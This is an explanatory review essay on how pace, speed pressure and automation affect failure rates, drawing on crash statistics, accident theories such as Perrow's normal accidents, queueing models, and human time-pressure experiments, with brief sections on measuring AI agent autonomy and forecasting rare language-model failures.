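# Speed Pressure and Failure Rates in High-Tempo Automated Systems

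## What is being asked, and how failures are counted

High-tempo automated systems are machines and programs that complete many actions with little or no human involvement in each one. Examples include trading engines, warehouse sorting lines, software release pipelines and AI agents. Psychologists, engineers and economists have studied whether working faster or handing work to such systems makes failures more frequent. They have looked in particular at failures that nobody planned for and at people skipping the checks that might have caught them.

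In a hypothetical accounts office, clerks make 1,000 invoice payments a day, and about one payment in 100,000 goes badly wrong. The firm then buys software that makes 100,000 payments a day. Should the managers expect more bad payments or fewer? The software may make errors that a careful clerk would not, or it may be more reliable than any clerk. The staff who watch it may have too little time to catch an error. And if the firm bought the software because suppliers were threatening to leave over late payment, the people who installed it may have rushed the testing.

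### Pace, pressure, automation and intervention time

Those worries concern different things. Pace is the number of actions a system or worker completes per unit of time. Speed pressure means deadlines, quotas or competition that reward finishing sooner, whatever the actual pace. Automation means transferring an action from a person to a machine or program. Intervention time runs from the first sign of an error to the last moment when someone can stop the harm. In the accounts office all four changed in the same month. This is common, which is why people so often treat them as one thing.

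Speed, time pressure and automation don't always occur together. On stock exchanges, rival firms' programs race to trade on the same piece of news, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that the typical race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. That is too short for anyone to hurry. Competition puts pressure on the firms' staff during the months when they write and test the code, though a firm could in principle take its time over that work and still own a very fast machine. Engineers on an aircraft programme two years behind its delivery date all work against a deadline, even though nobody would call the programme fast. Automation need not change the pace either, since an autopilot flies the aeroplane no faster than the pilot would.

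Intervention time depends less on pace than one might expect. If the payments software queues the day's transfers and releases them at midnight, a clerk who spots an error at noon has twelve hours to act. If it releases each transfer at once, the clerk has no time. This is close to what accident theorists call tight coupling, in which one step triggers the next with little time or slack to intervene. Engineers who design protective equipment use a similar measure called process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. Intervention time is usually shorter, because it starts only when the error first shows. *The Importance of Time*, a guide to the safety standards from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the test for a system that checks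 itself at intervals: the gap between checks plus the system's reaction time must be less than the process safety time. For a human supervisor, the equivalent sum is the time needed to notice the error, understand it and act.

### Unforeseen failures and corner-cutting

An unforeseen failure is a failure of a type that designers and operators had not planned for. Corner-cutting is knowingly skipping or weakening a required check or rule in order to finish.

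The word "knowingly" reflects the distinction safety regulators make between errors and violations. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls an unintended action an error and a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure a violation. It says violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done. HSA's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator, lists unrealistic workload and targets, which are forms of speed pressure, among the reasons people cut corners. But HSE also lists time pressure among the conditions that make errors more likely, so a rise in failures under a deadline does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule.

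Unforeseen failures and corner-cutting need different evidence. To call a failure unforeseen, an investigator has to know what the designers did foresee, from their hazard analyses, test plans and alarm lists. This is hard to judge, because after the event almost any failure can look like a variant of one the designers listed. To call an act corner-cutting, the investigator has to know what the rule required and whether the person knew it. HSE warns that people often mistake errors caused by poor training for violations. For an AI agent, the investigator has to rely on a log showing that the rule was in its instructions, instead of a training record.

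People usually discover an unforeseen failure through the damage it does, but a skipped check usually does no damage because on most days there is no problem to find. Accident records therefore include only a small part of all corner-cutting, and researchers have to look for the rest in audits, direct observation and logs.

### Rates, counts and severity

Exposure is the number of chances to fail: flights, trades, hours worked, code changes. Failures divided by actions give the failure rate per action, and failures divided by time give the failure rate per hour. A simple identity connects them:

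failures per hour = actions per hour × failure rate per action

The same arithmetic works for days, and in the accounts office it runs as follows.

| Who pays the invoices | Payments per day | Failure rate per payment | Average gap between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 days |
| Software as reliable as the clerks | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 day |
| Software ten times as reliable | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 days |

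With the better software, each payment is a tenth as likely to fail, but the office handles a hundred times as many payments, so it has ten times as many failures. A salesman who quotes the failure rate per payment and a manager who counts the complaints are both right. To keep failures at one every 100 days, the software would have to fail only once in 10 million payments, a hundredfold improvement.

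The identity is true by definition, whatever causes the failures. More actions therefore bring more failures unless the failure rate per action falls in proportion. But evidence is needed to establish whether that rate changes when pace or speed pressure rises, or when a machine takes over the work.

Safety engineers design with the same equation. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives it as hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any event to which a protective device must respond. Its example is a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a drum of waste gas. For a fixed tolerable frequency of the hazardous event, a valve system that faces two demands a year is allowed to fail on at most 5 in 1,000 of them. At twenty demands a year, the limit falls to 5 in 10,000,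 which moves the system into a stricter class of the international safety standard.

Driverless taxis show the difference between rates and counts. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That still comes to about 180 injury crashes, and the company notes that more miles bring more collisions. Waymo also argues that its service could raise the total number of crashes only if it increased overall mileage by more than 80 percent. The identity gives a different threshold, which depends on how many human-driven miles the taxis replace. Because their crash rate is less than a fifth of the human rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to raise the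 total number of crashes.

Calculating a failure rate requires a figure for exposure, such as miles driven. In June 2021 the American road safety regulator ordered carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but not the miles driven on those systems. Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that researchers therefore cannot calculate crash rates from these reports. The definition of a failure matters as much. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage or injury, while the regulator estimates that among human drivers 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Comparing the raw reports would make Waymo's taxis look far worse than they are.

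Besides the failure rates per action and per hour, a third measure is severity, the harm that one failure does. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour, yet a simple count gives each of these the same weight as a death. Multiplying failures per hour by average severity gives harm per hour. The accounts office could have ten times as many failures and suffer no more harm if each cost a tenth as much to correct. But software can also pay every supplier on a list twice before anyone checks, and one such failure may do more harm than years of clerks' mistakes.

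Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an early estimate of how many actions leave room for correction when taken by AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools. The company had its own model, Claude, classify 998,481 agent actions. Claude classified 0.8 percent of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For these actions, intervention time ends the moment the agent acts. Claude found some sign of a human in the loop for 73 percent of all actions, but the share was lower for the most complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest (87 percent).

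### Confounders and rare events

A confounder is a factor that varies along with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for that of the cause. Tesla's safety reports implied 43 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, its supervised system for steering and speed control, than with only active safety features such as automatic braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, reports that drivers did 93 percent of their Autopilot miles on fast roads, mostly freeways, but only about 30 percent of their other miles. Cars crash about twice as often per mile off the freeway. Given those figures, Autopilot would have appeared about 37 percent safer even if it had no effect on safety. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the advantage fell from 43 percent to 10 percent.

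Pace, speed pressure and automation confound one another in the same way. A firm tends to automate when orders are rising, and it may raise its targets and take on new staff in the same quarter, so a jump in failures that year could be due to any of these changes. An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomly assigning the deadline or the machine. A researcher working from records has to measure the other factors and adjust for them, as Goodall did, and can do this only for factors that were recorded.

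Rare failures are also hard to measure, because a clean record proves little until it is very long. If each action fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it takes about 3/*p* actions without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. The report estimated that 100 test cars running day and night would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo's much larger service has now driven almost that far, but the company still reports no separate figure for fatal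 crashes because it has too few miles to test one.

For the accounts office, 3/*p* is 300,000 clean payments, which take the clerks 300 days and the software three. A fast process produces evidence as quickly as it produces failures, which is an advantage wherever the firm can tolerate the failures it learns from. Short trials make slow processes look more reliable than they are. Analog Devices notes that at a constant failure rate, 63 percent of units have failed by the average time to failure and 37 percent still work. By the same formula, the clerks, who make a bad payment every 100 days on average, have a 74 percent chance of a month without one.

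The gap between testing and use is especially large for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They write the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure on query *i*. If every *p* were 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, and a million queries in use would almost certainly contain one.

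The probabilities vary enormously, and a few queries carry much of the risk, so an average from a small test can miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it. They used 900 queries to forecast how readily a model would give out dangerous chemical or biological information across 90,000. In 86 percent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk, which is a loose margin but required only a hundredth of the queries.

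### The kinds of evidence

Theories of accidents describe how speed and automation might raise or lower the failure rate per action, but not by how much. Experiments on people vary the deadline or the machine's help while holding the task fixed, but the tasks are usually short and artificial. Experiments on AI agents use the same design, and researchers can easily repeat them with one sentence of the instructions changed. Aviation authorities count flights and hours as well as accidents, so they have exposure figures that most industries lack. Exchanges time-stamp every order, so market data cover the fastest processes of all, but they mostly record prices rather than errors. Confounding is worst in injury and defect records from factories and warehouses, where quotas and machines often arrive together. Software teams log each change and repair, so they can compare their work before and after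 they adopt AI tools. Investigators of single failures can reconstruct who knew what, and when, in more detail than any statistic provides, but because they start from a failure, they have no count of the times the same shortcut did no harm.

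## Theories of why speed and automation should or should not cause accidents

Accident theorists disagree about whether a faster pace raises the failure rate per action, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged. Most of their theories date from the 25 years after the 1979 partial reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Normal accidents

Four things went wrong together at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Perrow describes the accident in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on the theory he set out in a 1984 book. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow thinks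 the whole core could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident, meaning that the design makes it possible, however rarely it happens. It requires a system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity. Parts sit close together, share supplies and feed back on one another, so failures in different places can combine in ways no designer foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which removes the time to intervene. Perrow's fuller definition of tight coupling also includes a fixed order of steps and little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

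Designers cannot list every combination of failed parts because there are too many. A plant with only 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failed parts and about 3.9 million sets of four. Most of these are harmless, but no test plan covers them all.

Perrow placed industries and institutions on a two-by-two chart. A few of his examples are enough to show the idea.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
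|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A fault in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to run another, so faults in the two can interact unexpectedly. A dam failure can be impossible to stop, but engineers can understand why it happened. A university has many unexpected interactions, but someone can fill in for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

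In this theory, speed matters because managers may choose tight coupling to get the highest throughput, and because production pressure makes small failures more common. A pure system accident, in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, can still happen without such pressure. If an accident requires four independent small failures at once, and pressure doubles the probability of each, the accident becomes 16 times as likely. If one deadline causes several of the failures, they are no longer independent, and the accident can be even more likely.

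The theory therefore predicts that among plants of similar size and hazard, the complex and tightly coupled ones will have more accidents, and that a complex plant will become more dangerous if it speeds up by removing slack. It gives no reason to expect unforeseen failures from a fast but simple process. Perrow also says that system accidents are rare, and that single-component failures, which people could have prevented, are far more common.

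### Drift, trade-offs and spare capacity

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued from court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters that organisations had moved steadily towards these accidents under pressure to cut costs. He doubted that coincidence explained them.

In Rasmussen's model, people at work have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork, and both pushes lead towards the safety boundary. Small day-to-day variations in how people work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, let them discover which shortcuts save money or effort, and they keep using those shortcuts.

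Nobody notices the drift because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. Someone who skips one check sees no harm because the other checks still hold, but that person's safety margin depends on what colleagues elsewhere have skipped. Rasmussen, for example, traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, to ship design, cargo loading, passenger numbers, timetables and a changed docking procedure, all handled by separate departments. Each department was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see the whole system. He argues that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

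Rasmussen's theory implies that corner-cutting should grow between accidents wherever cost or speed pressure persists. Audits repeated over several years could disprove this. Rasmussen expects safety campaigns to help only while they continue, and people to use up any extra margin that engineers give them. He prefers making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting staff practise near it. But he does not say how to measure the distance to the boundary or how fast firms drift towards it, so after an accident an investigator can always conclude that the firm had drifted.

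The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off applies a similar idea to a single task. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) describes people as dividing limited time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out. They cannot maximise both, and an activity needs at least a little of each to succeed. When output matters most, people prepare and check less. *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, guidance for air traffic services, describes this pattern during peaks in demand. People keep taking the shortcut because it usually works. If staffing is fixed, the checking done per action should therefore fall as pace rises, which researchers can test using work logs. The principle is much weaker as an explanation of past failures, because almost any failure looks like too little thoroughness in hindsight.

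David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, thinks better equipment relieves the pressure only temporarily. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states a "law of stretched systems", that people exploit any improvement to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity. Woods quotes a review of the Gulf War, which found that designers had meant much of the new equipment to reduce operators' fatigue and simplify their tasks, but commanders used it to demand more of them. On this view, a firm that buys more reliable payments software will soon send more payments through it or employ fewer people to check them. Woods calls this a law, but his evidence is a pattern seen in many workplaces. An organisation that kept its spare capacity for years under competition would be a counterexample.

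### A queue in front of one reviewer

Queueing theory shows how much a worker gains by checking less. Suppose that one person reviews the output of an automated system and clears 10 items an hour on average. The simplest model, known as M/M/1, assumes that items arrive at random at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly around six minutes (with an exponential distribution), and that items wait their turn and never leave the queue. In the long run, the average time in the system, including the review itself, is

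W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of items the reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

From the top row to the bottom, arrivals rise by less than a quarter, but the delay grows twentyfold. At 10 arrivals an hour, the queue has no stable length. The delay only slows the service if the system holds each item until the reviewer approves it, but if the system acts before the review, a bad action at the bottom row's arrival rate goes unnoticed for 10 hours on average.

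When items arrive at 9.9 an hour, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each instead of six can clear 15 an hour, which cuts the average time in the system from 10 hours to 12 minutes. Even a diligent reviewer could find that attractive. If the firm instead buys a tool that lets the reviewer clear 20 items an hour with the same care, the average time in the system falls to about six minutes. But if managers then raise arrivals to 19.8 an hour, as Woods would expect, it rises to five hours.

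The 10-hour figure depends on the model's assumptions. Items wait because arrivals and review times are irregular. If items arrived at even intervals, 9.9 an hour, and every review took exactly six minutes, no item would wait. The figure is also a long-run average. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, an empty queue takes thousands of hours to approach it, so an office that clears its backlog every evening would never reach it. Finally, the model assumes that reviewers work at a constant speed, but real reviewers work faster when they see a backlog.

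### The ironies of automation

Automating the work and keeping a person to supervise it creates a different problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied industrial control rooms, where computers were taking over from manual operators. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who think people are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including stepping in when something goes wrong.

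Operators who no longer run a process by hand lose the skill to do it. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Operators therefore take over late, out of practice and poorly informed, when the process needs more skill than usual.

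Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge argues that if the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Trading engines are an extreme case. Where a human must monitor the details, she says, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the human can follow, even if this is technically inefficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

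If her argument is right, people who supervise a dependable machine will take over more slowly and less well than people who have been running the process themselves, and the gap will widen the longer the machine runs without trouble. Automation can still reduce accidents overall. If a machine cuts emergencies to a tenth and its supervisors mishandle three times as large a share of them, mishandled emergencies still fall by 70 percent.

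*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation. Safety engineers use training, procedures and design to reduce variability in how people work, but according to the paper, few of these measures would succeed if people didn't adapt by varying how they work. The newcomer at Three Mile Island illustrates this. If the paper is right, a firm that removes people from a process also loses recoveries that don't appear in failure statistics.

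### Corrections that arrive late

Bainbridge observed that an operator who is out of practice may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Such operators wait to see the effect of each adjustment before making the next, and by then the adjustment they are making is out of date. Pilots can do the same to an aeroplane. A talk published by IT Revolution describes how the nose rises, the pilot pushes the stick forward, the nose drops, and the pilot pulls back too hard. The simplest mathematical model of this is

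dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance from the target, τ is the delay before a correction responds to an error, and k is the strength of the correction. In this model, k and τ are constant, corrections are proportional to the error and have no upper limit, no new disturbance arrives, and the process would stay where it was if left alone.

Between swings that die away and swings that grow lies a steady swing, x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives

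ω·sin(ωt) = k·cos(ωt)·cos(ωτ) + k·sin(ωt)·sin(ωτ)

For this to hold at every moment, cos(ωτ) must be zero and ω must equal k·sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = k, so the borderline is k·τ = π/2, or about 1.57. Below that value the process settles, and above it each swing is larger than the last.

An operator who corrects at a rate of half the observed error per minute has a k of 0.5. With a delay of two minutes, k·τ is 1, and the process overshoots but settles. With a delay of four minutes, k·τ is 2, and the corrections make the error grow. The longest tolerable delay is 3.1 minutes. If the plant runs ten times as fast, so that each adjustment takes effect ten times as quickly, that limit falls to 19 seconds, but the operator reacts no faster than before. Gentler corrections would restore stability but would leave each error in place for longer.

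Regulation has delays too. Rasmussen estimated that detailed safety rules took six to ten years to write, while the technology changed much faster. With an eight-year delay, the swings in the model grow once a regulator corrects more than about a fifth of the observed problem each year. The equation leaves out regulators' attempts to anticipate problems, so this figure is not a literal estimate.

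The limit applies to the product of k and τ, so a fast system can be stable if its operators also learn of errors quickly.

### Small, frequent changes

Many software engineers reason this way when they argue for releasing changes more often. *The New Normal*, by the software consultancy Cognitect, describes a firm whose trading desks can change their software in about five minutes. If one desk makes a mistake, all the others continue to trade. In Perrow's terms, the firm has chosen loose coupling to go fast, the opposite of the trade-off he describes in power stations. Cognitect warns that software tends to become more interconnected unless engineers keep working to prevent it. Cognitect sells this kind of work, and its example includes no count of failures.

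The arithmetic behind the argument for small releases is sound within its assumptions. Suppose that each change has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, and that a team has 50 changes ready. If the team releases them together, the release has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one fault. If it does, engineers must search 50 changes for the cause, and undoing the release also removes the good changes. If the team releases the changes one at a time, the expected number of faults is the same, but engineers can trace a fault that appears immediately to the change that caused it and undo only that change. Separate releases also avoid exposing users to 1,225 untried pairs of changes on the same day.

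Smaller changes should shorten repairs and limit damage, but they do not necessarily lower the failure rate per change. This advantage disappears when a fault stays hidden for months, because hundreds of later changes may depend on it by then. It also disappears when the harm is immediate and permanent, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file. The argument does not apply to a team that releases more often because it has stopped testing. Software delivery data is needed to determine whether frequent releases go with fewer failures in practice.

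### High tempo with few failures

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, challenged the theory of normal accidents with a case where it should have predicted accidents. They followed two American aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific, under four captains. Crews in their late teens and early twenties launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck, among fuel and live bombs. Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months.

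Their best numerical evidence concerns the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, crews must set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed, so they may make 600 to 1,000 settings on a busy day. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. If the settings were independent and the records complete, the true rate of such losses was below about three in a million settings, with 95 percent confidence. Experienced staff recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million.

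They credit the way the crews organise the work. As many as a dozen people listen while the settings are called out, ready to react to anything unusual. Anyone on deck who sees a danger, even the most junior sailor, must halt flying and is not penalised for being wrong. Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires local judgement, and that an organisation can hardly have both. The carriers came close to having both, with a strict hierarchy on paper and a much flatter one during flying. Most officers could also do several jobs besides their own in an emergency. To a lesser extent, the Navy kept units working below capacity so that they could take on one another's tasks. Given the queue model and Woods's law, one would look for this kind of slack.

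When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They managed, but the researchers saw noticeably higher risks to people and equipment. So the carriers' safety at high pace depended on preparation, which speed pressure could reduce.

Critics question whether these were the right organisations to study. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that air traffic control, another favourite example of the high-reliability school, is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow gives the same explanation, and Rochlin and colleagues also note that civil controllers keep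 a wide safety margin. Air traffic control therefore supports the case for loose coupling but does little to show that organisation can make up for tight coupling.

The carriers are harder to dismiss because Rochlin and colleagues found a ship so complex that nobody, on board or ashore, knew every task and its order. When one of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the deck model, the result was so jammed that the crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. But Dulac and colleagues say the carriers too were loosely coupled, since in peacetime an aircraft can wait or divert, and they quote other high-reliability research in which staff have nearly full knowledge of their technology.

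Dulac and colleagues also argue that combat would change the results, because operating speed would then compete with safety. This is plausible, but they found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war. One of their two examples is the grounding of the *Enterprise*. Rochlin and colleagues say this happened off San Diego, possibly because of a demanding exercise, so it is better evidence about pressure than about combat.

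A low error rate with the cables also doesn't show that the ship as a whole is safe. Dulac and colleagues describe the accident rate in carrier landings as high compared with many other dangerous activities, and *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the high-reliability school, concedes that the original research covered only parts of larger organisations. The long-run trend is more favourable, with US Navy aircraft losses falling from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These figures don't account for hours flown, but flying would have had to fall more than a hundredfold to explain the whole drop.

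### Sagan's test and the charge that the theory cannot fail

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in a 1993 book on the American nuclear weapons system. Nobody had started a nuclear war by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school. Sagan examined the system's accidents and near misses to see which theory explained them better. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate, because training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. Perrow is not a neutral source, since this conclusion supports his own theory. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, because one safeguard failed but something else prevented the disaster. The findings about poor learning are stronger evidence against the high-reliability school, which says that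 such organisations learn well.

Sagan went on to argue that backup devices may do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues accept that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for extra safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But Dulac and colleagues disagree that accidents are therefore inevitable. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts, and lifeboats save passengers even when nobody foresaw why the ship would sink.

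Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory, for two reasons. A plant that has run safely for 40 years may still have its normal accident tomorrow. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, so the analyst can get either answer by moving it. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and apply to very few accidents. He thinks that attempts to add interest groups and power to the theory, as Sagan did, replace it rather than expand it.

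Disagreement over how to classify famous disasters supports the complaint about definitions. Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting Perrow's criteria, but Perrow says neither was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

Silvast and Kelman answer their own criticism by arguing that the theory is worth teaching even if it is a truism, because societies keep building as though it were false. That is a reason to heed the theory, but it doesn't make it testable. A better reply is to drop the claim that accidents are inevitable and compare accident rates instead. An analyst can score plants for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records, then check whether plants with higher scores have higher accident rates. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker did something close to this for the petroleum industry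 in 1999, and that their results supported his theory.

Perrow has also accepted some evidence against his theory. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed over the date, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought and that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. A critic could say he changed what counts as a system after he knew the result. His forecast that growing air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis" is harder to reinterpret, because it predicts the number of accidents and can fail if the accident rate falls faster than flying grows.

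Haavik (2021) observes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that such debates helped build and sustain the research communities on each side, which may partly explain why the argument has lasted so long. But the theories do predict different outcomes when pace rises.

| Theory | Prediction when pace rises | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | More unforeseen failures in complex systems that lose slack | Complex, tightly coupled plants have no more accidents than simple ones of similar hazard |
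| Drift to the boundary | Corner-cutting grows over time if cost or speed pressure comes with the pace | Repeated audits find no growth under lasting pressure |
| Efficiency-thoroughness trade-off | Less checking per action at fixed staffing | Checking per action stays the same |
| Law of stretched systems | People use up any new spare capacity | Organisations under pressure keep their slack for years |
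| Ironies of automation | Supervisors catch fewer errors in time and take over badly | Supervisors do as well as people who run the process by hand |
| High-reliability organisations | The failure rate per action need not rise, given training, slack and authority to stop | Well-prepared organisations fail as often as others at the same pace |
| Small, frequent changes | Each failure does less damage and takes less time to repair | Frequent small releases take as long to repair as large ones |

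## Experiments on people under time pressure and people supervising automation

In most experiments where psychologists set the pace, hurrying raises the failure rate per action. But the size of the effect varies widely, and the results are much less consistent on whether hurried people rely more on machines or cheat more.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. In the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, the brain adds up noisy evidence over time, and the person answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* describes hurrying as a lowering of the thresholds. The person then needs less evidence to answer, so a short run of misleading evidence is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

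In the simplest version of the model, halving the thresholds reduces the odds of being right to their square root. A careful worker who gives 49 right answers for every wrong one (2 percent errors) drops to 7 (12.5 percent). A careless worker who gives 4 right answers for every wrong one (20 percent errors) drops to 2 (33 percent). Halving the thresholds therefore multiplies the error rate about sixfold for the careful worker and by less than two for the careless one.

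Two experiments give an idea of the range. *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* reports on 13 people who did a visual motion task and were told sometimes to be accurate and sometimes to be fast. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports on 32 people who judged moving dots under similar instructions. The last two columns of the table give the results as rates, excluding the pauses between decisions.

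| Group and instruction | Time per decision | Errors | Errors per minute | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 people, be accurate | 0.593 seconds | 2% | 2 | 99 |
| 13 people, be fast | 0.498 seconds | 10% | 12 | 108 |
| 32 people, be accurate | 0.832 seconds | 21.2% | 15 | 57 |
| 32 people, be fast | 0.650 seconds | 23.8% | 22 | 70 |

The group of 13 worked 19 percent faster and made six times as many errors per minute, but gave only 9 percent more correct answers. For them, hurrying was worthwhile only if an error did no more harm than a correct answer did good. The group of 32 did better, gaining two extra correct answers for each extra error. A bad invoice payment costs far more than a good one earns, so an accounts office would lose money by hurrying at either ratio.

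### Accelerated air traffic simulation

The safety target for air traffic management is at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million operating hours. By the 3/*p* rule, a new system would have to run for about 194 million hours without an accident to show that it met the target, but simulations with real controllers usually last a few hundred hours.

In *Accelerated Risk Analysis in ATM*, Meyer, Gaunitz and Fricke (2014) tried to shorten the wait for accident data with a method from product testing. Engineers run a component hot or overloaded until it fails, then use the result to estimate how long it would last under normal conditions. Meyer and colleagues used time pressure instead of heat, and runway incursions instead of accidents. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is in a runway's protected area but should not be there. Incursions are about 100 times as common as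 runway collisions.

Researchers trained three transport engineering students for ten hours and put each in charge of a simulation of Frankfurt airport that ran at twice normal speed. Each student raced a software controller that handled a copy of the same traffic and took either 30 or 20 seconds for each clearance. A clock showed the student's lead, and an alarm grew louder as the lead shrank. When the lead ran out, two more aircraft joined the queue and the session took longer. The researchers used a rival rather than heavier traffic to create time pressure because extra traffic would have changed the work.

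With the faster rival, the rate of incursions per take-off clearance rose for all three students, by very different amounts. Their average time to grant a clearance changed little, falling from about 39 seconds to 36 for one student and from 39 to 35 for another, and rising from 41 to 44 for the third. Speed pressure seems to have raised the failure rate per action without making the students work much faster. Evidence of such an effect is rare, but this evidence is weak because the students were still learning during the experiment and three people are too few to rule out chance.

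Error rates from an accelerated test can be scaled back to normal conditions only if pressure multiplies every kind of error by the same factor. For example, a controller might normally misjudge a gap once in a million clearances and press a wrong button once in a million. If pressure makes misjudged gaps ten times as common but doesn't affect wrong button presses, the test will show 11 errors per million clearances. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 1.1 per million for normal conditions, but the true rate is 2.

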